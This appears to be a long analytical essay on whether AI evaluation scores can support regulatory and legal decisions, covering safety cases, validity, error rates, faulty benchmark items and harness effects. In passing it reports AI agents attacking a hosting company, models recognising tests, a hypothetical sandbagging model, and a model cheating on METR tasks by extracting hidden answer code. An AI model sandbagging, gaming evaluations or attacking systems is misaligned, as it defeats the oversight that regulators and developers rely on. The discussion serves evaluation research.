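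American courts have no comparable system for qualifying a tool in advance. In 2016, the president's science advisers came close to writing a context of use for DNA-mixture software, but judges did not have to follow it. In *Gissantaner*, a federal appeals court allowed a result from outside the advisers' limits. For the voice program, a judge could write the limits into the ruling, for example by admitting results only for English speech of at least thirty seconds on a telephone line.

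### Safety cases

Validating a liver grade is a narrow task. The nearest equivalent for the safety of a whole AI system is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power.

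*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends drawing the argument as a flow chart in goal structuring notation, a British convention, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. For the triage assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe for adults with new symptoms. The supporting claims might be that it rarely gives unsafe advice, that patients understand the advice, that the company will notice if performance gets worse, and that the company can withdraw the assistant quickly. The score of 4 in 1,000 supports only the first supporting claim.

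A safety case can also include a probability for each claim and a combined probability for all of them. If the four supporting claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The regulator might find each claim convincing and still decide that 81% is too low.

Some safety arguments depend on test scores more than others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of current systems could argue that their models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument rests almost entirely on tests of dangerous capabilities. Once a model is clearly capable enough, its developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe, and a capability score cannot establish either.

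OpenAI took up the idea on 29 September 2026, two months after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover how to train models to behave as intended, contain them and monitor them. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment.

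The guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the model if it does so too often. A good score for behaviour would then count for less if the model could tell it was being tested. The guidelines also call for senior leaders to approve training, colleagues to record their dissent, and the company to list the remaining risks.

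The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought these measures would greatly improve on current practice. But he doubted that even all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he was uneasy about relying on lists of risks. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. So OpenAI writes the argument, runs many of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. A nuclear operator also writes its own safety case, but an outside regulator has to accept it.

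### Too lenient or too expensive

People who want knowledge of the internals think the middle position is too lenient. A stated use can only list conditions that somebody has thought of. Nobody who approved the horse classifier for "photographs of horses" would have added "with a copyright tag". A sandbagging model could also meet all three conditions for generalisation, on a test that the developer had never seen and whose cases were numerous and perfectly random. The score would then accurately estimate how the model behaves in tests, but not how it behaves in use.

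Defenders can reply that a model behaving differently outside the test is a failure of extrapolation, and that their method at least identifies the assumption that needs support. Anyone who wants to use the score has to show that the model behaves the same way outside the test. This is easy for the voice program, since nobody thinks it can recognise a validation study. For a large language model, the best support may come from its internals. The objection therefore seems right about some systems, and for those the middle position requires much of what its critics want.

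People who treat tests as measuring instruments have the opposite complaint, that justifying each use separately takes too much work. Schools don't write a new argument each time they buy a thermometer, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could list. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, warns that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long". A small company might have to repeat much of that work whenever it updated its model.

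The comparison with thermometers is a little unfair, because they have stated uses too, and a clinical thermometer is no good for checking an oven. But supporting each use of a score is still expensive. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose breaking arguments into standard steps that people can reuse. This should work well for generalisation, where one good record of how someone collected the cases can serve many users. Arguments for extrapolation are harder to share. Several companies testing MASH drugs can use AIM-NASH in the same way, but the maker of a triage assistant would probably have to pay for its own clinical trial. The FDA's approach of asking for more evidence when more is at stake seems the best way to limit the expense.

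### Five conditions for accepting a score

A regulator or judge who takes the middle position can check a score against five conditions. The score has to meet all of them, because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another.

- The test measures the right construct, so a statute about unsafe advice needs a test of advice and not a medical licensing exam.
- Someone has estimated the error, separately for each kind of mistake that matters, and it is small enough for the decision.
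- There is evidence that performance in the test carries over to the stated use, including the people, the conditions and the version of the system.
- Somebody independent of the developer controls the test or can repeat it.
- The people whom the decision affects can challenge the score, with enough access to the test and the system to find a mistake.

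## Does the score measure what the law asks about?

Someone has to define the construct a law refers to before anyone can check whether a test measures it. Legislators often leave that definition to others. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems and places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Other laws require only that products be "safe". Regulators, standards bodies and developers have to turn these phrases into definitions, tasks and grading rules, and they tend to lose some of the meaning in doing so.

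### What gets lost between the phrase and the tasks

The legislators in the invented triage example presumably wanted to protect patients from harm. Suppose the regulator's committee defines unsafe advice as advice to seek less care than a doctor would recommend. This leaves out correct advice that is so confusing that the patient ignores it. Doctors then write 1,000 cases, each a single message listing every symptom, which leaves out patients who mention their chest pain only when asked. The graders mark each answer safe or unsafe, so an overlooked heart attack counts the same as an overlooked broken finger. Each of these choices is reasonable, but the resulting score is an imperfect measure of the harm the legislators were worried about.

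Psychologists have ways to check how closely a test score reflects the construct it is meant to measure, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies them to AI. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the whole construct or only the parts that are easy to grade. Criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with an outside measure, such as what later happened to patients. Scores should also correlate with scores on related tests, and should not simply track some other property.

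That last requirement is hard for tests of "safety" to meet. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general capabilities. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing". This may not matter much for triage, since an assistant that knows more medicine probably gives safer advice. It matters more if the law is concerned with poisoning, because a model that knows more chemistry could be more useful to poisoners.

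Researchers often do not explain what their benchmarks measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found problems with the concepts, tasks and scoring that weakened the conclusions people drew. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a disputed definition of the concept they were meant to measure or did not define it, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

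These figures show how often researchers justified their tests. They don't show how often the tests were wrong, because a benchmark can be good even if its makers never defended it. The review covered academic publications, and a regulator's own test could be better or worse. Still, a regulator that adopts a well-known benchmark shouldn't assume that somebody has already justified it.

### Four choices about accuracy

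In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are correct. The AI Act uses it more broadly to mean how well a system performs its intended task. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examine what this requires of a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app's makers claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

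The paper identifies four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. The triage assistant shows how each choice can change the result. The figures below are invented, and the example assumes that an authority must apply the AI Act's open wording instead of the triage statute's fixed rule.

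Whether a system passes can depend on which cases the error rate covers. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test cases are emergencies, and all 4 unsafe answers told an emergency patient to wait. The error rate is 0.4% across all cases, which is below a limit of 1%, but 10% across the emergencies, which is ten times the limit. A health-service manager could defend the lower figure because it describes the average conversation, while an emergency doctor could defend the higher one because bad advice is most likely to kill those 40 patients.

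A court has the same problem with the voice-comparison program. A judge who is told only its overall accuracy doesn't learn how often it wrongly matches different speakers, which is the error rate that matters most to the defendant. Suppose the validation study used 500 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 500 from different speakers, and the program made 10 mistakes. It would be 99% accurate, but it could have wrongly matched anywhere from none of the different-speaker pairs, if all 10 mistakes were missed matches, to 2% of them, if all 10 were false matches.

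**The balance.** Suppose a rival triage assistant sends all 40 emergency patients to hospital, along with 10 people who did not need to go. Its recall, the share of emergencies it caught, is 1. Its precision, the share of its hospital referrals that were right, is 40 in 50, or 0.8. Engineers often combine precision P and recall R into an F-score:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A higher β gives recall more weight. The rival, which missed no emergencies, scores 0.89 with the usual setting of β = 1 and 0.95 with β = 2. If the pass mark is 0.9, it fails with β = 1 and passes with β = 2.

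Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β affects the final score non-linearly, so an outsider would struggle to infer the underlying priorities from it. Reporting precision and recall separately makes those priorities easier to see, but the authority then has to set a limit for each, which again requires deciding how to weigh one against the other.

Suppose 900 of the test cases imitate fluent English speakers and 100 imitate people writing in a second language, and the assistant gave 1 unsafe answer to the fluent group and 3 to the second-language group. In a country with the same mix of patients, the expected rate of unsafe advice is 0.4%, and the assistant passes. In one of its cities, where 40% of patients write in a second language, the expected rate is 0.6 × 1/900 + 0.4 × 3/100, or about 1.3%, so the assistant fails there.

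Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the test as in the full dataset. But combining several characteristics creates many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and two medical outcomes make 100 combinations, so 1,000 cases give an average of 10 for each. Developers may settle for the right overall numbers of women and of Black patients, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn can give a poor estimate for Black women.

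The acceptable error rate depends on what the system would replace. Suppose nurses on a telephone line give unsafe advice in 0.3% of the same cases. If the assistant will replace them, its 0.4% looks too high. If it will answer at night, when patients have nobody else to ask, 0.4% may be a great improvement. In the melanoma example, a program that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to a family doctor could perhaps be allowed to do worse. Some people would demand more of a machine than of a person, because its decisions are harder to contest.

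The paper is a legal and technical analysis, so it cannot show how often these choices change the verdict on real products. Melanoma is a relatively easy case because each test photograph comes with an accepted label. For free-text advice, people also have to argue about what the label should be.

Under the AI Act, the developer must list its metrics, justify them and report accuracy for relevant groups. In most cases, it also assesses its own compliance. The European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave most value judgements to developers and, eventually, enforcement authorities. If so, a developer could follow the standard and still choose whichever defensible metric its product passes.

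### What popular benchmarks leave out

A test can measure something well and still miss the risks a law addresses. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. From the code they took 13 capabilities, such as assisting cyberattacks, and 9 "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. They then checked each of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions to see which of these it tested.

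There were too many questions for any team to read, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead. They first checked it against human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Across the six benchmarks, more than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. Only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. These capabilities are central to worries about people losing control of AI, so high scores on all six benchmarks would give a developer almost no evidence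 about that risk.

The large numbers overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues counted 88,648 questions from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. But a student who gets a date wrong in a history exam is not hallucinating. The team counted another 9,502 questions as tests of handling several media, though most only described a picture or diagram in words. The researchers acknowledge both problems and argue that real coverage is even thinner than their figures suggest.

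The zeros are probably right for these six benchmarks, since an exam is an unlikely way to test whether a model can evade oversight. But the check against human experts offers little support for them. If the sample contained no questions about evading oversight, the check could not show whether Gemini would have identified one.

The study also cannot show that no tests of these capabilities exist, because it left out coding benchmarks, which may be relevant to AI research, and the confidential evaluations that developers commission from organisations such as METR and Apollo. The team replies that the confidential evaluations are not part of any public, standardised system of accountability, which in its view confirms the gap. It advises regulators to supplement benchmark scores with other evidence, such as adversarial testing and monitoring of systems in use. Under the AI Act, the Commission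 can also ask developers for unpublished results.

### A formula for "high-impact capabilities"

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests how to turn this definition into a number. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

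They start with a basket of public benchmarks, each of which should be widely accepted, cheap to run and still hard enough to separate the best models. The basket has MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and HumanEval (programming problems). It also has parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test longer tasks in software and machine learning. To save money, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for example, would need no further tests.

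They combine the results with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores along which the models differ most. They tried this on 33 models, using only the four cheaper benchmarks, and got

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

where each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. This single score captured 69% of the variation between the models. Once the authors adjusted for scale, the four benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so a simple average would probably have ranked the models in much the same way.

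The threshold is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, but called this choice arbitrary and left the enforcement authority to choose the actual reference model. By their figures, 9 of the 33 models reached GPT-4o's score. If they had chosen o1-preview, another OpenAI model in the same table, only 2 would have qualified. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have surpassed GPT-4o if it had scored less than two percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond.

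The paper describes the trial as a proof of concept with many known faults. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its limit on tokens (units of text) before it gave an answer. An authority that applied the formula mechanically would have cleared the model because of this fault in the test set-up. The paper also says that nobody has fully established what the combined score means, and it recommends revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

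Leaving out one benchmark at a time produced rankings that agreed closely with the original, at 0.91 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the same order. This suggests the ranking is robust, but a model near the threshold could still change legal category.

The formula fits the Act's definition fairly well, but it is much less informative about the risk of large-scale harm, which is the Act's reason for singling these models out. Of the 115,700 MMLU questions that Prandi and colleagues examined, only 29 tested offensive cyber capabilities. A model could qualify because it is good at mathematics, before anyone had checked whether it could help with an attack. That is acceptable if the score only decides which models need closer examination, but treating it as a measure of danger would be a serious mistake.

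### Choices that no better test removes

Some critics think better tests can solve only part of the problem. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco object to combined scores mainly because such scores hide trade-offs. A model may become safer but less transparent, and its combined score can still rise. They recommend keeping several measures that limit one another. For a hiring system, these might be how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up on new applicants. They accept that someone still has to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

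They also argue that measures lose value once developers aim at them, and propose that benchmarks expire unless someone revalidates them. Their essay gives examples of this decline but does not estimate how fast it happens, so it offers little help in choosing an expiry date.

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who makes the choices. They describe how researchers came to rely on one automated tool, the Perspective API, to decide which text counts as toxic, until its definition became a standard that few questioned. They want regulators to give different groups places to debate and challenge how a system is evaluated. Most of their argument concerns unfairness within AI research, and they say little about what a regulator should do if the groups still disagree.

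The critics are clearly right about some choices. Suppose a more cautious version of the triage assistant would catch the 4 emergencies it missed by sending 400 more people to hospital, or 100 extra trips for each emergency caught. A larger test could measure both numbers more precisely, but it could not show whether 100 trips is too many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even the idea of an exchange rate is controversial, because some people deny that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

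Defenders of testing can reply that the law routinely draws lines like this. Scotland lowered its drink-driving limit in 2014, while England kept its higher one. The two countries accepted different levels of risk, but courts in both could still rely on a breath analyser's reading. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is also a convention. Hobbhahn and colleagues divide the work similarly, with researchers producing the score and the authority choosing the threshold on legal and policy grounds.

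This is a good reply to the objection about thresholds, if someone accountable sets them in public. It is weaker for the other three choices. The Scottish and English authorities agreed about what alcohol was, but two committees may disagree about which advice counts as unsafe.

A legislature could also settle that by convention, for instance by defining unsafe advice as advice that two out of three emergency doctors would call dangerous. The test would then have a clear construct, doctors' opinions, but someone would still have to show that those opinions predict harm to patients. People who treat tests as measuring instruments may accept such a definition if it is public and stable. Branford and Kraft would want patients to be able to reopen it. For many systems under the AI Act, the company that wants to sell the product will write the first draft of the definition.

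## How much error does a score carry?

A legislature can define unsafe advice by convention, but a regulator has to estimate how often an assistant will give it. In the invented triage example, the estimate is based on 4 unsafe answers in 1,000 cases. Part of the error comes from which cases the doctors happened to write, and adding more cases will reduce it. The rest comes from the grader, faulty cases and the software around the assistant, and adding more cases would not remove it.

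### Four unsafe answers in a thousand

Suppose for now that the graders make no mistakes and the cases are independent. An assistant that gave unsafe advice exactly 1% of the time, which is too often for the statute, would average 10 unsafe answers per test. Sometimes it would be lucky. If X is the number of unsafe answers and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases from 1,000, the chance of 4 or fewer is

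P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k), summed from k = 0 to 4,

which comes to about 2.9%.

Whether 2.9% is small enough depends on the decision rule. Statisticians often calculate a 95% upper limit, the true rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 4 in 1,000 that limit is about 0.91%, so the assistant passes. But a 95% confidence interval usually has two ends, and each end gets half of the 5%. The upper end is then about 1.02%, so the assistant fails, even though both calculations are exact.

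The table compares four rules the regulator might adopt.

| The assistant passes if | Most unsafe answers allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.4% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is below 1% | 3 | 43% | 1% |
| The one-sided 95% upper limit is below 1% | 4 | 63% | 3% |
| The score itself is below 1% | 9 | 99% | 46% |
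| The test fails to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 1% | 15 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The last row corresponds to Cen and Alur's presumption that a system complies, and the first two to the presumption that it doesn't. The one-sided limit probably suits this statute best, since it doesn't matter under the law whether the assistant is safer than its score suggests. The regulator has to choose the limit before anyone sees the score, because afterwards the company and its critics would each have a reasonable argument for the one that suited them.

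The one-sided rule can reject good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.4% would fail it 37% of the time, but only about 1% of the time if the test used 3,000 cases. A company can also improve its chances by retaking the test. If it submitted twenty versions, each with a true rate of exactly 1% and each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 44%. The regulator therefore needs to know how many attempts the company made.

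### The test's own cases and others like them

Suppose the regulator runs the same 1,000 cases ten more times, and the assistant gives unsafe answers to the same 4 every time. The regulator now knows almost exactly how the assistant does on these cases, but it has learned nothing new about how the assistant would do on other cases the doctors might have written, so the upper limit for those is still about 0.91%.

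*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether an update has made the assistant worse on a fixed set of cases. The statute is about conversations with the public, so applying it requires at least generalized accuracy.

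Evaluators often report an average score without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. They then calculate its margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n, where n is the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could truthfully say that one model did better on this test without having good evidence that it would do better on a new set of similar questions.

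Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a method that statisticians already use in other fields. A simple version looks like this:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ − dᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that system j answers question i correctly, aⱼ is the system's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions and estimates how much they vary. The system's generalized accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over that population.

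Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 large language models and three benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler averages but had narrower margins of error. It requires extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a short guide to the publication, lists a small benchmark and a large number of systems among the situations that suit the method. A regulator with one triage assistant and 4 unsafe answers would probably gain little from it.

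The method also separates two reasons for a mediocre score. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about reading simple tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the set about spotting invalid logic, the same model more often changed its answer to the same question. This difference could matter for a licence, because the company can send patients to a nurse if the triage assistant always fails on the same few scenarios, but can't tell which patients to send if it fails occasionally on everything.

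Question writers may also be poor judges of what is hard for a machine. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the writers gave. A regulator that asks doctors to include many hard cases may get cases that are hard for doctors but not necessarily for the machine.

### A hundred scenarios in ten versions

Writing 1,000 separate cases is slow, so the doctors might write 100 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing the patient's age or the wording. The cases would then fail Freiesleben and Zezulka's independence condition, because an assistant that mishandles one version of a scenario is more likely to mishandle the other nine.

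Suppose the correlation between results on two versions of the same scenario is ρ = 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always match. With m versions of each scenario, the usual approximation is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m = 10, so the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. The score is still 0.4%, but the one-sided upper limit rises from 0.91% to about 1.8%. The assistant now clearly fails, whichever 95% limit the regulator uses.

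More versions of each scenario would hardly help, because 100 scenarios with this correlation can never provide more information than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent cases. Even a perfect score on 333 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.9%, barely within the legal limit. A company that reports "1,000 cases" without saying how many scenarios they came from omits a number that can determine the verdict.

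### How many clean runs rule out a rare harm?

A perfect score doesn't show that a system's failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

So if the voice-comparison program made no false matches on 500 independent pairs of different speakers, its false-match rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. A jury that heard only "no errors in 500 comparisons" might assume a much lower rate. The upper limit would be higher if the 500 pairs came from recordings of only thirty people.

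Tests for grave harms can require an impractical number of runs. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total. A doctor who spent one minute on each transcript would take 5,000 hours to read 300,000 of them.

Testers can sometimes reduce the number of runs they need by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose a certain mistake could only happen when a patient describes a possible heart attack, and telephone records show that one conversation in 1,000 includes such a description. An overall rate of one mistake in 100,000 conversations is then the same as one in 100 among those conversations, so about 300 runs without the mistake are enough, instead of about 300,000. But this depends on knowing where the mistake can happen, which is much harder for a large language model than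 for a breath analyser.

### When the grader is wrong

A regulator with hundreds of thousands of transcripts will probably use an automated grader, and the grader will make two kinds of mistake. Let m be the share of unsafe answers it misses and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If the true rate of unsafe answers is p, the grader will on average flag a share q of all answers:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

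Rearranging this gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

The formula works as long as m and f add up to less than 1.

Suppose the triage grader misses 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. The 4 flags in 1,000 then give a corrected rate of (0.004 − 0.001)/0.799, or about 0.38%, slightly below the raw 0.4%. But the same correction raises the one-sided upper limit from 0.91% to about 1.02%, so an assistant that passed under this rule now fails even though its estimated rate fell.

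The correction also treats m and f as known, but testers estimate them from a limited number of transcripts. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4%, the grader would wrongly flag 4 answers even if every answer were safe. To show that the rate is lower, a tester needs about 750 safe answers with no false alarms.

Misses are harder to study because unsafe answers are rare. The International Network's guide recommends checking an AI grader on a representative sample, but at a rate of 0.4%, one of 250 transcripts would contain about one unsafe answer. The tester would have to add many answers that doctors already know to be unsafe, and these should resemble the ones the assistant gives.

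Researchers often skip such checks. Caban examined 55 publications on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and found that 26 didn't report agreement between graders corrected for chance. He chose the publications deliberately to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He proposes requiring agreement of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect, before anyone uses a score to decide on deployment or compliance. A regulator would still need m and f for the formula, because a single agreement figure combines misses with false alarms.

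### Faulty items

Some of the error in a score can come from faulty test questions. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a model a bug report from a real software project and then runs hidden tests on its repair. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems had passed a review by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

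Many of the hidden tests rejected good repairs. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the fault and still fail for choosing another name.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It implies about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. The audit would have missed most problems with the opposite fault, where a test accepts a bad repair.

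OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

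This time the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers thought that in 9.4% of the tasks the most serious fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents put this figure at 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a good programmer can satisfy an unreasonable test. Caban cites a worse case, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test.

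Faulty items matter most when the pass mark is strict. If the doctors' answer key were wrong in 5 of the 1,000 triage cases, a perfect assistant would receive 5 unsafe marks and fail the one-sided rule. A regulator that sets a limit of 1% needs an answer key with an error rate far below 1%.

Total scores reveal almost nothing about such faults. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, and each answer with its grade. Its authors have collected such records for more than 10 million answers to over 160,000 questions. Developers may train on published questions, but a regulator could demand the same records in confidence. The argument is stronger still for a court, because a defence expert who can see which pairs of voices the program confused can check whether those speakers resembled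 the defendant, which the average error rate does not show.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

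The difference comes mainly from the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two headline scores used different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

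OpenAI had already complained about the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead.

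OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its argument is reasonable. It uses these settings in its own products, so a test without them measures a system its customers don't use. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use the Standard harness, which lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now reports both figures.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the improvement between the two models.

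For the triage assistant, the regulator should test with the harness that patients will use, and treat a change of harness as a new version. To test whether a model is dangerous, it is better to use the most effective known harness, because a criminal can pick the settings that work. If a law set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, whether Astra scored above it would depend on which harness the drafters had in mind. Testing on more games would not settle this, because the choice of harness is not a matter of sampling error.

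A score can also depend on the simulated user. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. A regulator that tests the triage assistant on simulated patients would also have to specify the simulator.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) obtained three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

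| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and says its tasks cannot give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours.

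The usual rule gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which looks tolerable, but both of the other estimates lie outside it. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that remains once the rules are fixed, so it can't show whether another defensible rule would give a different answer. METR adds that prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats.

Each way of treating cheating is defensible. Someone hiring a programmer would count it as failure, while a person worried about cyberattacks might see a model's success in extracting hidden information as evidence of a dangerous skill. METR used other evidence, including OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

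A regulator can still use figures like these if its decision doesn't depend on which treatment it chooses. A rule for models with a time horizon above 4 hours, for example, would cover Sol under all three. If the threshold were 50 hours, the regulator would have to decide what counts as cheating before it could tell whether the rule covered Sol.

### How bank supervisors count errors

Bank supervisors have judged models by counting their errors since the 1990s. A bank must hold capital against possible trading losses, and supervisors may let it use its own risk model to calculate how much. Each day the model produces a "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors then compare these figures with the actual results, a process called backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the method for an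 international group of supervisors, and the current rules keep its main structure.

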